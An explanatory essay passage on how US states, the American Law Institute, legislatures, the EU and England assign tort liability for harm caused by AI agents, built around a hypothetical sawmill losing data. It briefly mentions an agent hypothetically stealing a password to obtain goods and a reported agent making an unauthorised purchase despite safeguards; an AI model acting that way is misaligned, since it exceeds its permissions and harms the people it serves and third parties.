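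This advice complicates any attempt to measure convergence. Suppose Ohio applies negligence to an ordering agent, Texas applies product liability to a companion chatbot and Pennsylvania applies malpractice law to a diagnostic system. A count of "AI liability rules" would show three different rules. But the courts might agree completely, if each would have decided the other two cases the same way as the court that heard them.

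Comparing rulings on one use of AI at a time removes the false disagreement but leaves fewer rulings on each question. If thirty state high courts each decide one AI case, spread evenly over five uses, each use has only six rulings, too few to show either convergence or fragmentation. Sorting by use also lets judges easily avoid a precedent they dislike by describing the new system as a different kind of AI, so some differences that seem to come from the use will be real disagreements between courts.

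### One verdict, several results

Even in states that agree on the standard of care, the same jury findings can lead to different payments. Suppose a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the furniture maker, which is bankrupt, 30 per cent on the model firm, and 10 per cent on the sawmill, which kept no backups.

| How the state treats the victim's fault | How it treats several defendants | Sawmill collects |
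|---|---|---|
| Reduces the award (comparative negligence) | Any one defendant may have to pay everything owed (joint and several) | $900,000 |
| Reduces the award | Only a defendant with most of the fault may have to pay everything | $300,000 |
| Reduces the award | Each pays its own share (proportionate) | $300,000 |
| Bars the claim (contributory negligence) | Any rule | $0 |

If the jury found the sawmill only 1 per cent at fault, the sawmill could collect $990,000, nearly its whole loss, in the first kind of state but still nothing in the last. Two of the four states that still generally bar such claims, North Carolina and Virginia, also do not recognise strict product liability, so a sawmill there would have to prove that somebody else was careless and that it had made no mistake itself.

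Many other states bar a victim from recovering damages only if its fault reaches a set level. Under a 50 per cent bar, a sawmill that is 49 per cent at fault recovers $510,000, and one that is 50 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Under a 51 per cent bar, the second sawmill would recover $500,000.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, call such thresholds "liability cliffs". In a study published in November 2026, they examined whether the cliffs affect how jurors divide fault, and what happens to the blame people place on AI itself. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four stories about accidents with generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data.

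Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI system. They then learned that the system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, a third of them learned rules with no threshold at which a small change in someone's share of the fault sharply changes the payments, while the others learned one rule with such a threshold. All of them then divided the fault again, using a calculator that showed how their percentages would change the payments.

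In the first round, 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system. When they had to move that blame elsewhere, they put some of it on the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers counted. If a juror moves 5 percentage points of fault from the AI to a previously blameless sawmill, the sawmill loses $50,000 in a comparative negligence state and $1 million in Virginia.

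Participants rarely moved their answers across a cliff after learning the rule. Those who did gave reasons such as a new assumption about the facts, and did not mention the rule or the money. Real juries may behave differently, because they hear evidence and deliberate together. The study cites earlier research in which juries in states with a 51 per cent bar were less likely than those in states without one to put more than half the fault on the victim, though the cases in those states may also have differed.

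The study also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, on the grounds that two firms can divide the loss by contract. That works while both are solvent, but not when the furniture maker goes bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. If the rule also covered careless model firms, the sawmill could collect $900,000 instead of $300,000 in a proportionate-liability state. It would still collect nothing in a state where its own 10 per cent share of the fault bars the claim.

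## Attempts to set one rule by Restatement or statute

A legislature could decide by statute whether the sawmill's 10 per cent share of the fault should defeat its claim, without waiting for a suitable case. A text from a private body can also save time, as section 402A did by giving judges in dozens of states the same words to adopt. By early December 2026 the American Law Institute was drafting a text on AI, California had a short statute in force, members of Congress had proposed several federal rules, and the European Union was days away from applying a new law on defective products.

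### The American Law Institute's AI project

The American Law Institute's council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads the drafting as reporter. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers, later joined as associate reporter. They are writing Principles of the Law rather than a Restatement because, as Geistfeld explained in the Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), courts had not yet decided enough AI cases to restate. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), a law firm's summary of an interview with Geistfeld, quotes the aim as finding "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require".

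Richard Revesz, a former director of the American Law Institute, explained the difference between the Institute's Restatements and its Principles in The ALI Adviser. The drafters of a Restatement look for the majority rule, recent trends, the rule that fits best with the rest of the law, and evidence about which rule works better. If 30 states have chosen one rule but the 20 that ruled most recently chose another, the drafters may side with the 20, as long as they say so and explain why. Principles mainly address legislatures, agencies and companies, and often take the form of best practices. They can also address courts in a field with little established law.

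The label affects how much authority a text carries. Judges who adopted section 402A could present it as a summary of other courts' decisions, even though few cases clearly supported it. A judge who adopts a principle on AI cannot make that claim, because the Institute has acknowledged that the case law is too thin.

The project was still at the first drafting stage in late 2026. According to the American Law Institute's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025), the reporter writes a Preliminary Draft for advisers and interested members to discuss, then a revised version for the council, then a Tentative Draft for the whole membership to vote on at an annual meeting. The first Preliminary Draft on AI appeared in autumn 2025. In May 2026 members voted on drafts about defamation, property and corporate governance, among others, but not on AI, according to the institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026). The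 advisers were due to meet on October 30 to discuss another Preliminary Draft, so the earliest possible vote on any part is May 2027.

Finishing the whole text will take much longer. The Institute's Restatement on tort remedies took from 2019 to 2026, and the one on copyright took from 2014 to 2025. At the faster pace, the AI text would be complete in late 2031. Suppose fourteen states then adopted one of its rules within three years, as happened with section 402A, and no more than three states chose a different one. If that share held for the required ten years, case law on that question would converge in about 2044.

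Courts can adopt a Restatement's rules before the final volume comes out. Once the Institute's members approve a Tentative Draft, it represents the Institute's position and lawyers can cite it. Hawaii's supreme court adopted the remedies Restatement's approach to punitive damages before the Institute had published the official text.

### What the Principles will cover

The project covers physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage, but not purely financial loss. A finished text would therefore help the sawmill only if deleted records count as property. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite OpenAI's safeguards against such purchases. The Principles would not cover that loss, or the much larger one in the Davos sponsorship case. The Institute says it may later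 consider a broader approach.

Only members and participants can read the drafts, but related articles posted on The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* give some clues to the arguments under discussion. They include Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence, an argument that strict liability for AI companies would make it substantially more expensive to compensate victims through insurance, and a criticism of the third Restatement for effectively discarding the consumer expectations test. These articles suggest a text that relies on reasonable care but gives some weight to what people may expect of a working system, though this is a guess because posts on the site do not necessarily represent the Institute's position.

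The repeat players are closely involved this time, unlike the manufacturers in *Greenman*. The advisers named on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page include lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, lawyers for injured people, three federal appeals judges, a Colorado Supreme Court justice, and Catherine Sharkey, who with Kenneth Abraham favours different rules for different uses of AI. Companies that helped to shape a text may be less inclined to fight it in every state, which would favour convergence. But the drafters may have to write vague rules to get such a varied group to agree, and courts can adopt a vague rule and still disagree about what it requires.

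That has happened to the Institute's second Restatement of Conflict of Laws. Many states follow it in name, but judges often cite its open-ended general provisions and ignore the specific ones, even when a specific one answers the question before them.

### How often courts adopt the Institute's work

American courts had cited the Institute's Restatements and Principles more than 225,000 times by June 2025, but they adopt them much less often. *The Institute in the Courts*, an article in The ALI Adviser, reports that state courts cited them over 1,000 times in the 2022–23 fiscal year, including 462 citations to the Restatements of Torts. Only seven state high courts adopted any section of a Restatement that year, and the article's examples all concern different sections, on subjects from wills to the refund of insurance premiums. Adoptions like these bring a few states under Restatement rules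 without bringing any two of them closer on the same question.

Courts can also adopt a section decades after the Institute publishes it. In 2025 Nevada's high court adopted a 1998 section on companies that sell another firm's product as their own. The rule could matter for AI because many vendors sell agents under their own brand that run on another company's model.

The record of Principles is worse, at least in the one case that researchers have studied closely. In 2002 the Institute published Principles proposing sweeping changes to divorce law. ABA Journal's *Opening Statements* reports a 2008 study that found only one state, West Virginia, had passed legislation referring to them. About 100 cases had cited them since drafting began in 1990, and courts had rejected the proposals more than one and a half times as often as they had accepted them. An outspoken critic of the proposals co-wrote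 the study, and the proposals' chief reporter called its method flawed. Family law is mostly statutory and politically charged, so judges had less freedom to adopt new rules than they have in tort. The AI project asks for smaller changes, because it starts from existing tort law.

Some legislatures now resist the Institute directly. In 2022 Missouri's legislature passed a bill stating that secondary sources such as Restatements are not the law or public policy of the state, according to the American Tort Reform Association's *Controversial Restatement Adopted by American Law Institute* (2022). The association, which campaigns against expanding liability, expected other states to copy the bill. Kentucky legislators had used similar wording in a dispute over the Institute's Restatement on liability insurance. Masters and Fehling (2020), in *The American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law,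 Liability Insurance*, found that judges who cited that Restatement were not following it blindly. Indiana's high court adopted one of its sections in 2025 despite the opposition. A law like Missouri's leaves judges free to be persuaded by the Institute's reasoning, but it discourages them from adopting a section in a single sentence, which is how section 402A spread so quickly.

### State statutes that remove or add defences

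California's AB 316 is the clearest statute on harm by autonomous systems. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which the bill added, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly gave final approval by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), despite opposition from the state's Chamber of Commerce and a technology industry group. The statute took effect on January 1, 2026.

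The statute changes less than it appears to, and the law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The sawmill must still prove carelessness or a defect, and the statute does not determine which of several companies should pay. Defendants keep their other defences, including evidence that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Suppose the agent stole a sawmill employee's password to get timber. In California, the furniture maker could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected an ordering tool to steal a password. The two arguments rely on almost the same facts, and a jury might accept the permitted one because it believes the agent acted on its own, which is the reasoning the legislature prohibited. California's trial judges will have to decide how to separate the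 two arguments, and they could disagree until an appeals court rules.

Even so, AB 316 makes California the first of the ten jurisdictions needed for convergence on the narrow question of whether an AI system's autonomy is a defence. Utah's related 2024 rule covers only violations of consumer protection statutes. Utah and Idaho also deny AI legal personhood by statute, so their courts cannot treat the agent itself as the responsible party.

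Other laws help defendants. Haykel describes immunity as a "carrot" that legislators can offer in return for outside audits and public disclosure. Supporters hope that protected companies will be more open about their practices and prevent more accidents. Victims of the accidents that still happen would bear their own losses unless a no-fault fund paid them, which is another option that Haykel considers. No state had given AI developers general immunity from tort claims when Haykel wrote, but narrower protections exist. Utah gives suppliers of mental health chatbots a defence to some state claims if they keep and follow a detailed safety policy. Only the attorney general can enforce Texas's AI statute, which gives a defence to companies that substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would instead make developers strictly liable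 for some injuries to people who were not using the AI.

Legislatures can divide the states faster than courts can. If eleven states gave developers immunity, state law could not converge on the question even if the other 39 all made developers liable for carelessness. States that copy a reform can still end up with different rules, as they did with comparative negligence.

### Safety frameworks as evidence of reasonable care

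California's SB 53 creates no tort claim, but it may do more than AB 316 to define reasonable care in lawsuits. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers of advanced models to publish frameworks describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York passed a similar law.

A plaintiff could use a developer's framework to show that the company knew about a danger and had a practical way to reduce it. Breaking a promise in the framework would also be evidence of carelessness, as with any other public promise. But a jury would not have to find the company careless, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law requires.

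A plaintiff could also compare frameworks. If four of five large developers run a certain test, the fifth will have trouble calling the test impractical. But following usual industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

Negligence per se, which some of the ChatGPT plaintiffs rely on, fits the sawmill's claim poorly because it normally requires a harm of the kind the statute aims to prevent. SB 53 concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, while the sawmill lost $1 million.

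A developer usually publishes one framework for the whole country, so lawyers in Ohio and Texas could show their juries the same document. That might bring verdicts closer together even if courts don't agree on doctrine. But a company that expects plaintiffs to quote its framework in a complaint has a reason to write it vaguely.

### The European Union and England

The EU has written one product liability rule for 27 countries, while the American states cannot set a common rule by themselves. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI and software that runs on the supplier's servers, so European courts will not have to decide whether an app is a product, a question American courts have disputed. Victims do not have to prove carelessness. A court must presume that a product was defective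 if the company fails to hand over evidence the court ordered it to disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

The sawmill still could not recover under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the compensation for lost data excludes data used for professional purposes. A man whose agent deletes his family photographs could recover, but a company that loses a year of orders would have to rely on national law.

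The European Commission also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, so national laws on those claims still vary. The EU has unified product liability law for consumers' injuries and left claims between businesses to each country. Within the unified part, member states may not keep stricter or looser rules except on a few listed points. A national court that is unsure what the product liability directive means can ask the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer applies across the EU. American state courts have no equivalent court to ask about tort law.

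England has so far decided that it needs no new statute of this kind. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took comments on a draft legal statement until February 13, 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, and published the final version in July. Its main conclusion, according to Penningtons' *AI liability enters the real world*, is that the law of contract, negligence, professional liability and misrepresentation can generally handle harm caused by AI. The taskforce expects companies to divide most losses by contract and courts to apply negligence law where no contract does so. Professionals might be liable for using AI carelessly, and in some circumstances for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have.

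The statement is not binding, but judges have followed the taskforce before. In November 2019 it concluded that English law could treat cryptoassets as property, and a High Court judge adopted its analysis the next month. The AI statement may be less decisive, because it mostly refers judges to flexible standards such as reasonable care. English judges are still less likely than American judges to diverge, since the UK Supreme Court can correct any of them.

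### What Congress could do

Congress could set one rule for the whole United States, but the federal proposals differ in what they would leave for victims. Suppose Ohio makes AI developers strictly liable and Texas requires proof of negligence. A complete federal rule of negligence would require sawmills in both states to prove negligence. A federal minimum would guarantee each sawmill at least a negligence claim and let Ohio keep its stricter rule. A law that displaced state claims against developers without replacing them would leave both sawmills with no claim against the developer. The last two are easy to confuse in political debate because supporters of both speak of a national standard.

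The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would set a federal minimum. It would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers, including claims for defective design. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the Act would displace state law only where the two conflict. States could give stronger protection if it fits the Act's principles of "harm prevention, accountability, and transparency". The Act would settle whether AI can be the subject of a product claim, which is unclear under state law, but states could still differ above the minimum.

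President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 instructed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a single national framework. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so this one cannot repeal AB 316 or change Ohio's tort law. It also contains no rule about who pays for an accident.

Only Congress could go further, and it has been reluctant. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress displace state AI laws that impose undue burdens but preserve laws that apply to everyone, which would normally include negligence law. It also recommended barring states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful acts involving their models. That could protect OpenAI in the suits over the Florida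 State University shooting, depending on whether courts treat damages as a penalty. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released the same month would displace some state laws and create new product liability claims. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026.

Any federal statute would also produce new disagreements. Courts would have to decide which state rules conflict with the AI LEAD Act and which stronger protections fit its principles. Decisions about conflicts with federal law can have arbitrary results, as they have for medicines. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that patients could sue the maker of a brand-name drug under state law for inadequate warnings. In 2011 it held that they could not bring such claims against the makers of generic versions, which must carry the same warnings as the original. A patient's claim could then depend on which version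 the pharmacist had supplied.

If the AI LEAD Act raised twenty new questions of interpretation, Taboni's rate suggests that about seven would divide the appeals courts. At Beim and Rader's rate, the Supreme Court would settle two or three of those, and Congress seldom resolves the rest. The law under the Act would still be more uniform than state tort law, because twelve regional appeals courts can give fewer different answers than fifty state high courts, and the Supreme Court can overrule all twelve. The Act would give up some of this uniformity by letting each state add its own protections.
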